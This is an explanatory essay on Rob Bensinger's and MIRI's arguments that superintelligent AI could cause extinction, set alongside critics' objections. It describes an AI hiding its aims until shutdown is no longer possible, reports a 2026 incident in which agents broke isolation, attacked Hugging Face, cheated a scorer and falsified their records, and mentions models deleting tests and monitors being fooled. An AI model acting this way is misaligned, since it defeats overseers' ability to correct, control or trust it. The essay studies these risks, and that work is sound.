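# Rob Bensinger's X threads on why superintelligent AI could kill everyone

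## Who Rob Bensinger is and where his threads can be read

Rob Bensinger works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, focused on AI systems more capable than people. He thinks that if anyone builds such systems with roughly today's methods, the systems will probably kill everyone. Since 2022 he has explained this view on X (called Twitter until July 2023), often in threads, which are linked posts by one author. He has copied some of this writing to LessWrong and the EA Forum, where it is much easier to find. LessWrong is a discussion site mostly about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum is one for effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good.

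In a comment from the spring of 2026, Bensinger mentions that he has been at MIRI for 13 years, so he joined around 2013. His LessWrong posts include some of his work for MIRI, such as its end-of-year update for 2024 and a post about an appearance by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on the Bankless podcast. They also include essays he wrote in his own name. On his LessWrong profile, he notes that his posts and comments there reflect his own views and not necessarily his employer's, and adds that "we agree about an awful lot".

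Strictly speaking, that note applies only to LessWrong, and Bensinger's personal writing is not sharply separate from MIRI's work. MIRI has put one of his personal essays, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), on its website. His threads are a fair guide to how people at MIRI think, but they are not official statements of its position.

### What MIRI argues for

MIRI began in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history its staff did mathematical research on how to build a safe AI. They now put much of their effort into policy and public persuasion. The fullest short statement of MIRI's position is *The Problem* (2024), which Bensinger wrote with colleagues. It makes five claims: AI progress will not stop at the human level; an AI well beyond that level would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; building an AI like that with the wrong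 goals would be lethal; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this. MIRI holds that if researchers go ahead with anything like the field's current understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

MIRI wants an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that international monitoring might start at anything more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 (GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run AI). Some readers took this as a plan to forbid people from owning nine graphics cards, which Bensinger calls a straw man. The number is a threshold for checking how the chips are used, and the chips are data-centre parts that cost around $30,000 each in 2025.

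### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI.

By 2023, Bensinger found the term AGI too loose for his purposes, since on some definitions GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, might already have qualified. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) therefore uses a more specific threshold, "STEM-level AGI", or "STEM AI" for short. He means AI that is generally good at science and engineering, including in fields it was not built for (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). His example is the human brain, which can do astrophysics and category theory although evolution never selected for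 either. A program that plays Go better than any person falls far short, because it can only reason about Go positions.

He also gave two examples of work he expected people to automate only after building STEM-level AGI, if ever. One was performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating room. The other was matching smart human scientists across all their work in one hard science. He granted that a narrow system might manage either in principle, but he expected people to find the general method first.

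Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and an AI that pursues other goals is misaligned. In an AI takeover, AI systems control what happens in the world and humans no longer do. Takeover is distinct from extinction, though Bensinger expects takeover to lead to extinction. Some of the people he argues with give their probabilities for takeover, and a reader who takes those as probabilities of everyone dying will misjudge how much the two sides disagree.

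### The threads and their copies

Most of what Bensinger has said publicly about the danger since 2022 depends on the items below. Exact dates up to 2024 are those of the LessWrong copies in his list. The X versions may be older, and for most of them the gap is unknown.

- 21 June 2022: "The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML". This began on Twitter. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and podcast host, had asked for reactions to the charge that groups trying to build AGI were recklessly endangering the world. Two other people answered, and Bensinger presents his own text as the next reply. His subject is why researchers in machine learning (ML) so rarely talk about the risk aloud.

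- 18 April 2023: *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. This one also existed on Twitter first, in a different wording. The evidence is a comment under the LessWrong post that passes on a criticism by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who was responding to "the Twitter draft of this post". It lists ten reasons for worry and is the best single source for his argument.

- 13 December 2023: *AI Views Snapshots*. Bensinger (2023), in *AI Views Snapshots*, states at the top that he cross-posted it from Twitter and kept it simple for that reason. He was tired of discussions that sorted people into tribes such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". So he drew a chart of questions about AI, filled in his own answers, and encouraged Twitter regulars to post theirs.

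- 6 June 2024: "Response to Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness'". A cross-post from X, which he put on both forums. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a long report that urged the United States to get to superintelligence first. Bensinger agreed with him about how near and how dangerous the technology is, and disagreed about whether anyone could control it.

- September 2025: *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had reviewed the book on X. Bensinger's reply is on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Whether any of it appeared on X first is unclear, so it is safest to treat it as a forum post about a post on X.

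- 2026: criticism of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. This did begin on X. It includes a thread about *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then a shorter post in the spring, and then a long reply to a critic of that post. Bensinger copied the long reply to LessWrong as a comment.

Some of the later dates had to be worked out from X's post numbers, which encode the time of posting. They date the thread on Amodei's essay to 28 January 2026, and an earlier thread, in which Bensinger criticised how Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke publicly about AI risk, to 12 September 2024. The long reply links to a Yudkowsky post from 9 April 2026, so it was written on or after that date.

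He wrote several other essays in the spring of 2023, and nothing indicates that these started as threads. The most useful is Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), from 7 May. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger wrote something close to one, but warned that nobody he knew of had come to expect disaster through a crisp deduction. People had instead combined many separate lines of evidence, and different lines had mattered most to different people. His warning also applies when a thread makes the case look like a short deduction, in which refuting one step would remove the reason to worry.

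### How many people he reaches

About 15,700 accounts followed Bensinger on X in July 2026, an approximate figure from a site that collects follower counts. He usually answers people with bigger audiences, including Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies. Bensinger noted that X showed more than a hundred thousand views for MacAskill's review of the book. If a post of Bensinger's reached each of his followers exactly once, it would get less than a sixth as many views, though a post that others share can reach many more people than follow its author.

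The forum copies have their own audience. In the LessWrong list, the response to Aschenbrenner has 194 points and 27 comments, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* has 189 points and 73 comments. Votes from established LessWrong members count for more, so points reflect approval among regulars more than readership. Bensinger remarked that misunderstandings are less likely on LessWrong than on Twitter, because many more people there know the background. The comments under a copy are therefore poor evidence of how X users received the same text.

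### What the copies leave out

X is hard to search and its conversations branch, so a person who finds one post may never see the question it answered. The posts that remain easy to read are the ones Bensinger thought worth copying. Presumably those are his longer and more careful efforts, and the quick replies, jokes and small concessions that make up much of anyone's activity on X are mostly missing. Nobody can tell from the copies how often he makes a given argument, or whether he usually writes in the same tone. If the copies contain no answer to some objection, he may well have answered it in a reply that is now very hard to find.

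The quarrel over Anthropic shows how context gets lost. Someone had asked Bensinger why he thought there was only about a 55% chance that effective altruism had had a positive effect on AI risk. He wrote a quick follow-up and, not wanting to bury it in an existing discussion, published it as a separate post with no added explanation. He later called the post sloppy and the decision to publish it that way an error. His LessWrong comments include the clarification and an apology but not the original post, so people who rely on them learn about the post mainly through his later reservations.

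The wording also changes between versions. Pope criticized a phrase in the Twitter draft of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. LessWrong readers then argued about his criticism under the finished version, and one concluded that he had probably just misread Bensinger. It is hard to tell who was right without the draft. A text-only copy of *AI Views Snapshots* omits most of its substance, which is in a picture. It also omits Bensinger's own answers, which are in a second picture that he put behind a link so as not to influence people who wanted to fill in the chart themselves.

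Bensinger also leaves some things out on purpose. People at MIRI have long worried that talking about how to develop AI might speed up its development, and he describes this caution as one of the most annoying constraints on everything he has written there. In the 2023 essay, he gives rough timelines for AGI (perhaps 5 years or 15, probably not 50) but declines to argue for them, partly because a public debate about timing would require people to spell out how they expect AGI to come about. He thought that better public models of the path could bring the date closer. So when one of his threads is vague about how anyone would build the system he fears, the vagueness may be deliberate, and it is only weak evidence that he has no view.

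## The argument step by step

Bensinger's shortest statement of his argument is a reply to a Twitter user who had tried to explain in three steps how AI could kill everyone. First, AI quickly becomes very clever. Second, alignment is hard, much as it would be hard to make your remote descendants think you were a good person. Third, the AI probably starts some big project that ignores people, and kills them by accident. The user asked what was wrong with this. Bensinger corrected every step and later copied the exchange to LessWrong. He uses GPT-5 as an example of an incremental new model, so he was presumably writing before its release in August 2025.

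### AI that is good at science

Bensinger's first step has two parts. He claims that people will eventually work out how to make STEM AI, and that its impact will then be large, fast and discontinuous, meaning a much bigger jump than the earlier trend would suggest. He expects a jump because this would be a new sort of intelligence, not just "AlphaGo 2 or GPT-5" (AlphaGo was the program that beat the best human Go players). He expects the impact to be large and fast because science is powerful, people are bad at it, and people are not cheap software that improves as you add hardware. He warned that he had compressed this to fit Twitter and had left things out, such as AI systems improving themselves.

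The longer post, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, describes advantages AI could have over human scientists. People can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory at once. Engineers can aim directly for scientific ability, which evolution never did. Training a system also takes far more computing power than running it. If that stays true, a company that has just trained its first AI scientist will already have the hardware to run a great many copies. Bensinger thinks any one of several such advantages would be enough to take AI well past human scientists.

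A commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that nearly all of these points concern the upper limit on AI capability, when the claim was about speed. The commenter compared this to buildings, which reach about 500 metres today. Physics allows far taller ones, but nobody concludes that buildings will suddenly reach 50,000 metres. Another reader added that if a centrifuge takes an hour to run, no amount of intelligence will make it finish sooner.

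The skyscraper objection works against the points about memory and evolution. It is weaker against the point about hardware, which does concern speed, specifically how much thinking a developer could buy the day after training ends. How much that thinking would speed up science depends on how often scientists are waiting for ideas rather than for lab equipment.

### Why the goal never gets in

The Twitter user's comparison with descendants suggests that an AI starts out with the right values and drifts away from them. Bensinger agreed that keeping goals stable is part of the problem, but he thought the main difficulty was giving the AI the right goals in the first place. Machine-learning models are extremely opaque, and nobody has a reliable way to put a complex real-world goal into one.

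Bensinger compares the difficulty of alignment to that of building a large, novel program with strong security properties on the first try, while something is actively searching for its weak points. In the longer post, he points to the history of computer security, where robust software has almost always lagged far behind ordinary versions of the same software. He thinks that record justifies pessimism even before considering what is special about AI.

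Training makes things worse, because developers can only reward or penalise behaviour that they can observe, and some behaviour is too dangerous to allow even once. They cannot train a system not to kill people by using real examples of it killing people, so they have to use substitutes and hope that the lesson carries over. They also cannot check the result by looking inside the system. If an AI were designing nanotechnology, Bensinger would want to verify that it was thinking only about one particular room, that it represented the intended goal and was working toward it, and that it could not think about human beings at all. In 2023 he knew of no way to verify any of this, and saw no obvious way for existing lines of research to produce one, even with unlimited time.

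### Why the killing would be deliberate

Bensinger's last correction is that the AI would kill people on purpose, not by accident. It would have two reasons, neither involving hatred. It could use the atoms in people's bodies for its project, and people could interfere, for instance by building a rival superintelligence.

The change matters because it affects whether greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous. On Bensinger's account, a more capable system is better at noticing that people are in its way and at removing them. If carelessness were the only danger, a superintelligence might be safer than a less capable AI, because it should have fewer accidents.

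### The random-plan argument

Bensinger does not explain in the thread why an AI with some unplanned goal would want everyone's atoms, but he addresses the question in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* with a thought experiment about plans. He defines a plan as any sequence of actions, including thoughts and written output, that pushes the world toward a hard-to-reach state.

Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve an enormously ambitious technical goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running detailed copies of human brains on computers at high speed. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

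Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. First, the task is so hard that a successful plan will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, which help with almost any goal. Third, human bodies and the food, air and sunlight people need are resources, and people themselves are possible threats.

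Bensinger said the danger lay in the plan rather than in the AI's character. If the plan itself is lethal, even an AI that only recommends plans is dangerous, because people may carry out a recommendation without understanding it. He wanted to correct what he saw as a common mistake. Some people think AI is dangerous only if it becomes self-aware or turns into a mysterious thing called an agent, and others think of it as a lion, which is safe in a cage.

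Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who shares much of the worry, disliked this framing. In a Twitter reply that Bensinger copied under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Ngo wrote that agents trying to achieve goals were exactly what worried him, and that Bensinger was calling this a misconception.

#### Which plans does training favour?

Nobody picks plans at random, so the thought experiment matters only if real AI systems resemble it. Bensinger argued that machine learning was on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. In a footnote, he conceded that neither is a good approximation. He made the more modest point that people feel safe with plans because the plans they meet are weak or made by humans. AI systems, he argued, lack the psychology that humans share and will not stay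 weak.

Quintin Pope disputed the comparison. The standard training method repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network, in whatever direction reduces its errors. Pope denied that this is anything like choosing at random among all the networks that make few errors. He also noted that human plans do not look random, although a search process also produced human minds. One commenter replied that, in experiments, training tends to produce much the same kinds of networks as drawing random ones until one performs well. Others pointed out that Bensinger had explicitly favoured short plans, so he was not ignoring training's known tendency to find simple solutions.

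Pope answered that any training process can be described as random sampling with some bias, so to conclude that everyone dies, Bensinger would have to show which plans training is biased toward and how its biases differ from those of human learning. A commenter asked why it was not enough that they differ at all. Pope replied that people also differ from one another without all being disastrously misaligned with each other, and that training on human writing makes a network's biases at least somewhat more human. Bensinger noted at the time that he had not replied to Pope's original criticism. Another reader suggested the best repair to the argument, which was to drop the randomness and claim only that artificial networks will draw on plans that differ from human ones far more than any two people's plans differ from each other.

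Another objection is that even a random draw might not favour takeover plans. The draw favours short plans, and a plan to take over the world might well be longer than one that simply does the job. Takeover plans have the advantage if plans are selected for the highest possible chance of success. If an AI instead takes the first plan that looks good enough, the outcome depends on what kinds of plan it tends to think of first, which only evidence about real systems can show.

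Another commenter accepted that such plans would be lethal but called the argument mostly circular. The commenter's reasoning was that the shortest successful plan might be to run a small program and follow its output, and the program would turn out to be a dangerous superintelligence. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the story of how the plan kills everyone. His reply is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it does not address Pope's criticism, because a company training a language model is not searching through short programs.

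The thought experiment shows that success alone is very weak evidence of safety. To support the stronger claim that the AI systems companies actually build will choose lethal plans, Bensinger needs evidence about training, which the thought experiment cannot provide.

### The later version

*The Problem*, posted to LessWrong in August 2025, makes the case without the random plan. Bensinger was its main writer, and Mitchell Howe made major contributions. The essay gives goals, which Ngo had wanted at the centre, their own section. It argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it keeps steering back toward a win whatever its opponent does. An AI that can finish a long engineering project in a world full of surprises must keep returning to its task in the same way, and will treat people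 who interfere as one more obstacle.

The essay also divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. Like the thread, the essay treats inner alignment as the more basic difficulty. It draws an analogy to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced creatures who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led people to good food until people invented junk food.

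On whether a superintelligence could win, the essay compares it to, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, according to the essay, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But the essay says they would plan more carefully, run fewer tests, and work with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick experiments.

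LessWrong commenters argued at length about the thread's phrase "on the first try." A defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it will be able to burn the city down, and everything its keepers know about it will come from before that day. A critic accepted this but denied that it made the lessons likely to fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even though nobody tested it there. To show that failure is likely, you have to explain what changes when an AI becomes able to take over and why that change defeats the safety methods. The defender answered that the AI would be smarter than all of humanity, would have options it never had in training, and might have been written by earlier AIs. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but how much trouble is a matter of judgment, and the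 two sides disagreed about it.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to assess an argument made in steps is to multiply the probabilities of the steps. If you think each of three independent steps is 90% likely, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For five steps, the chance is about 59% if each is 90% likely, and about 33% if each is 80% likely. By this reasoning, someone can find every part of Bensinger's argument plausible and still think that people will probably survive.

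Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger and effective altruist, reasoned this way in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He went through five ways people might escape and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| Way of escape | Chance that it saves people | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces an aligned AI | 70% | 30% |
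| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to overpower people | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. Bensinger did not find this reassuring. He thinks a reader is much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and he wants the world to do much more about that risk.

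Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, praised that attitude but rejected the method. Yudkowsky named the method the multiple-stage fallacy about ten years ago, and he divides it into three errors. The first is failing to revise your estimates enough as you move through the stages. If ordinary training has failed to align an AI, you have learned that alignment is harder than you thought, and you should have less confidence in the next method. If the 70% chance that better methods work fell to 30% for that reason, the total would rise from 2.6% to about 6%. If the 60% chance of a successful shutdown also fell to 30%, the total would be over 10%.

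The second error is to overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. Bentham's Bulldog himself puts the risk from people misusing AI at 8%, outside this calculation. Harms adds that a single hostile AI might be enough even if nearly all the others were aligned, and that people might lose control gradually, without a noticeable takeover attempt. The third error is to give moderate probabilities to anything unfamiliar, which makes any event look unlikely if it is divided into enough stages. Harms shows that the same habit can also make doom look likely. A seemingly cautious estimate that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of dying out at some point.

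Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated some of this. He knew about the fallacy, said he was conditioning each stage on the failure of the earlier ones, and pointed out that people also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. Harms granted that Bentham's Bulldog had avoided the fallacy's crudest forms. The arithmetic is sound if the conditional probabilities are right, so the dispute is about those probabilities.

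His 2.6% is not directly comparable with MIRI's estimate, which assumes that governments do not respond aggressively and soon. *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% in that case. Two of the five escapes behind the 2.6% depend partly on people stopping AI development. Bentham's Bulldog counts a global ban under the first, and the fourth requires people to catch a dangerous AI and ban such systems. Without those two stages, his numbers give 7.2%, which is still far below 90%. Nearly all of the remaining gap is about whether alignment will work.

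In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that survival, rather than disaster, requires a long chain of successes, because many paths lead to disaster and few lead to a good outcome. He quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a lottery, where not knowing the result does not give you an even chance of winning. But he does not think this settles the matter, because people can manage long chains of successes when they know what they are doing. NASA's launches, for example, usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once.

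The same post includes a conversation in which Aryeh Englander presses Yudkowsky on this. Englander accepts that uncertainty within Yudkowsky's picture does not make survival more likely, but he asks about uncertainty over whether that picture is right, since other informed people have quite different ones, and most of theirs imply less danger. Yudkowsky answers that every doomed world would also contain many optimists, so their existence should not change his mind much. This is a reason to discount optimists in general, but it does not show that the ones in this dispute are wrong. When the conversation ended, Englander was still asking how Yudkowsky could be so sure.

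### The first step in 2026

In April 2023, Bensinger described GPT-4 as terrible at science and mathematics. He told a commenter named Ryan, under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, that he would call it "very soon" if AI passed the human range in those fields four years later, in April 2027. AI systems now prove major open theorems. He was right to expect very rapid progress, and a reader who thought AI would improve in a "plodding way" was much further off.

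The evidence for a discontinuity is weaker. Ryan had also expected AI to pass through the range of human ability within a few years, but he expected fairly steady improvement and put the chance of the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky describes at only about 5%. Since then AI has advanced through a succession of models, each somewhat better than the last, including GPT-5, Bensinger's example of merely incremental progress. So far this looks more like Ryan's forecast than the arrival of a new sort of intelligence.

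MIRI has also narrowed its claim about how quickly AI surpasses people. An early version of *The Problem* said that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A LessWrong reader objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and true of Go only if you start counting at the professional level. A defender of the essay agreed that the passage was hyperbolic. The current version says that in board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent "little or no time" at the level of top professionals before passing them.

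Bensinger could reply that the jump is still to come. When readers asked him in 2023 what he meant by STEM-level AGI, he described an AI at least as productive as a human scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science. He wanted the definition to include running experiments and using physical tools. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so an AI could prove great theorems and still not meet this definition. The reply fits what he wrote, but it means gradual progress below the threshold could never count against him.

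It is also hard to reconcile with a passage he quoted in support of short timelines, in which Nate Soares wrote in 2021 that good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". If Soares was right, AI that can do the rest of science should follow almost at once. If several years pass and AI is still much better at proofs than at laboratory work, then scientific abilities can develop separately more easily than Soares and Bensinger supposed, and the idea that one general ability unlocks all the sciences together will look doubtful.

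Bensinger's pessimism depends less on a sudden jump than the thread suggests. He told Ryan that two and a half years of working with STEM-level AGI before any system could destroy the world would hardly change his estimate of the danger, partly because nobody would know they had that long. Six years would start to give him noticeably more hope, though by then more groups would have the technology and each would have less time to spend on safety. Ryan thought that even a few years of visible, steady progress would matter a great deal to alignment researchers, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at around 35%. MacAskill also draws hope from gradual progress. Both think people could use near-human AI in the years just before superintelligence to learn how to align its successors, but Bensinger expects those years to be too few.

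## Replies to common objections

### "Just unplug it"

The years just before superintelligence would also be the time to switch off any system that turned dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum post, describes a meeting at which this was one of policymakers' key questions. The question is reasonable, since AI runs on chips that companies own, in buildings that people staff. A commenter under *The Problem* who studies the inner workings of language models pointed out that you normally run an agent (an AI that takes actions on its own) in a sealed-off environment and can interrupt it whenever you like. A better version of the objection adds that AI systems will become able to attempt serious harm before they become able to get away with it, so the first attempts will fail and warn people while the off switch still works.

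None of the threads that Bensinger copied to the forums is mainly about the objection that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off. His fullest answer is in *The Problem*, written with colleagues, which argues that an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. A capable AI therefore has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it has nothing like a survival instinct. While people can still switch it off, its best course is to behave well. Bensinger and his colleagues think "lay low and act nice" is such an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent people manage it. They compare safety tests to finding out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know they are being watched. On this view, a superintelligence would wait until nobody could detect it or nobody could do without it, and people would learn of the conflict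 too late to win it.

They also doubt that spotting the danger would be enough. Even if a careful company shut down its system, a careless one could still build another, and shutting AI down gets more expensive as more of the economy depends on it. So MIRI's first request to governments is for a broader kind of "off switch", in which they would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to monitored sites and settle in advance who gives the order to stop. Bensinger wants people to be able to unplug AI, but he thinks they must do it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

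The waiting strategy is hard to carry out, because an AI has to notice when people are testing it, keep its aims through training that might change them, and judge correctly when it is strong enough to act. Systems that do this badly should appear before systems that do it well. *The Problem* accepts that some already have, citing experiments in which models schemed incompetently, but objects that observers take the incompetence as a sign that the behaviour is harmless. A defender of the essay noted in the comments that coding models were already deleting tests they could not pass, and asked why there was no worldwide halt. Both sides therefore expect some warnings, and much of the disagreement is about whether people will act on them.

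The clearest warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get a passing score by cheating. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

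This is roughly what the warning-first view predicts. The agents did something alarming and left investigators an enormous written record of their reasoning. Warnings like this also change some minds. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum user who had been unimpressed by MIRI's book describes feeling for the first time that the danger was real.

Bensinger's side can point out that the isolation had failed for days among systems far weaker than a superintelligence. The episode also did not test the off switch. Activity dropped after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

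Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent group that assesses dangerous behaviour in AI systems. METR's other work gives a better idea of whether unplugging would succeed today. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, but could not make those deployments withstand a determined effort to shut them down. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that METR knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

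The missing power-seeking is hard to interpret because you would see none whether no current AI wanted power or one wanted it but knew it was too weak. The second explanation looks unlikely for now, because the most advanced models still reasoned in words when tasks were hard, and METR thought that monitoring those words would probably work. But the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about how visible the first move would be from the systems Bensinger worries about. The agents in that incident were trying to get a passing score and had nothing to gain by waiting years, while systems with long-range goals would have a reason to wait.

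### "It will understand what we want"

An AI smart enough to outwit everyone would surely know that people don't want to die. Current chatbots usually understand what you mean, including much that you leave unsaid, so the old stories about machines that grant wishes too literally now seem dated.

Bensinger answered an early form of the objection that a superintelligent AI would understand what people want and therefore do it in a 2013 LessWrong essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Knowing means being able to predict what people want, and caring means being motivated to bring it about. Programmers choose an AI's first goal while they still understand human values poorly. The AI may later understand those values perfectly, but it will still act on the goal it has. Telling it in advance to adopt better values once it is smart enough does not help, because the programmers would have to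 program that instruction correctly too.

An AI could know exactly what its developers were trying to train into it and have no inclination to comply. People are the standard example. Natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but MIRI's 2017 technical agenda points out that people who learn this do not suddenly decide that contraception is abhorrent.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares more optimistic about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of finding an explicit function that rates any outcome by human standards. This problem falls between getting an AI to know human values and getting it to care about them. Barnett did not accuse the three of expecting AI to misunderstand people. An AI could understand human values and still not provide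 such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. He argued that GPT-4 comes close to providing one, since you can ask it whether an outcome is good and get about the answer an ordinary person would give.

MIRI's researchers had often described specifying what people value as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail dramatically at such a task. He concluded that MIRI had predicted two hard problems, specifying what people value and getting an AI to care about it, and that the first was turning out easier than predicted.

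He also reread the genie essay and noticed that its AI cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote and ignores only what they meant. *The Problem*, published twelve years later, identifies inner alignment as the main difficulty, rather than badly worded goals, because developers cannot yet make an AI adopt any goal they choose. "Knows but doesn't care" describes both problems, which helps explain why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. Barnett's evidence is much more relevant to the first problem than to the second.

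Bensinger replied in the comments under Barnett's forum post, not in an X thread. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's level at language before it could match people at science. But he denied that this made alignment look easier, since MIRI's pessimism had never depended on AI being bad at language. He wanted to see a specific way to use a model's grasp of language to make a superintelligence safer before becoming much more optimistic.

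Another commenter had summed up Barnett's idea as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Bensinger's side replied that code for dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Plenty of people already have human-level moral judgement, and the difficulty is making a far more capable system act on it.

Critics thought the telephone was a bad comparison. They argued that a stranger on the phone cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning, whereas developers could build a language model into the system and make the model's understanding of human values part of the decision-making. Another commenter suggested making AI systems think out loud in text so that people can read their reasoning. Bensinger asked whether that would solve a major part of the problem. By 2026 the technique had become useful, and METR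 expected monitoring to work because of it, though METR also found that companies' monitoring systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Readable reasoning helps more than Bensinger's telephone comparison allows for, but it is still well short of a solution.

A year later, Barnett said he had been careless with his wording and restated his main point, that language models usually do what the user means as well as understanding it. In a separate comment in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he considered whether GPT-4's good conduct might be fake. He thought it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as it might in a person. He also predicted that models would become much more agentic within a few years and would stay roughly as willing to accept correction.

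One reply to him drew on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, to argue that pessimists had always expected an AI too weak to seize power to behave well. Such an AI need not be pretending. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

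If both sides expected good behaviour from weak systems, seeing it should shift opinion only a little. Bad behaviour should count for more, and there has been a fair amount. METR reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. This is a limited and visible case of knowing without caring, and it counts against Barnett's claim that models do what their users mean. It is much weaker evidence that an AI will have goals with no place for people, because a passing score is close to what developers reward in training, and developers can see this failure and try to correct it.

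Anthropic relies on more than good character when it assesses the danger from its own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models. Good behaviour of the kind Barnett describes supports the claim about hidden misalignment, but the claim about capabilities is no reason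 to think a stronger model would be safe.

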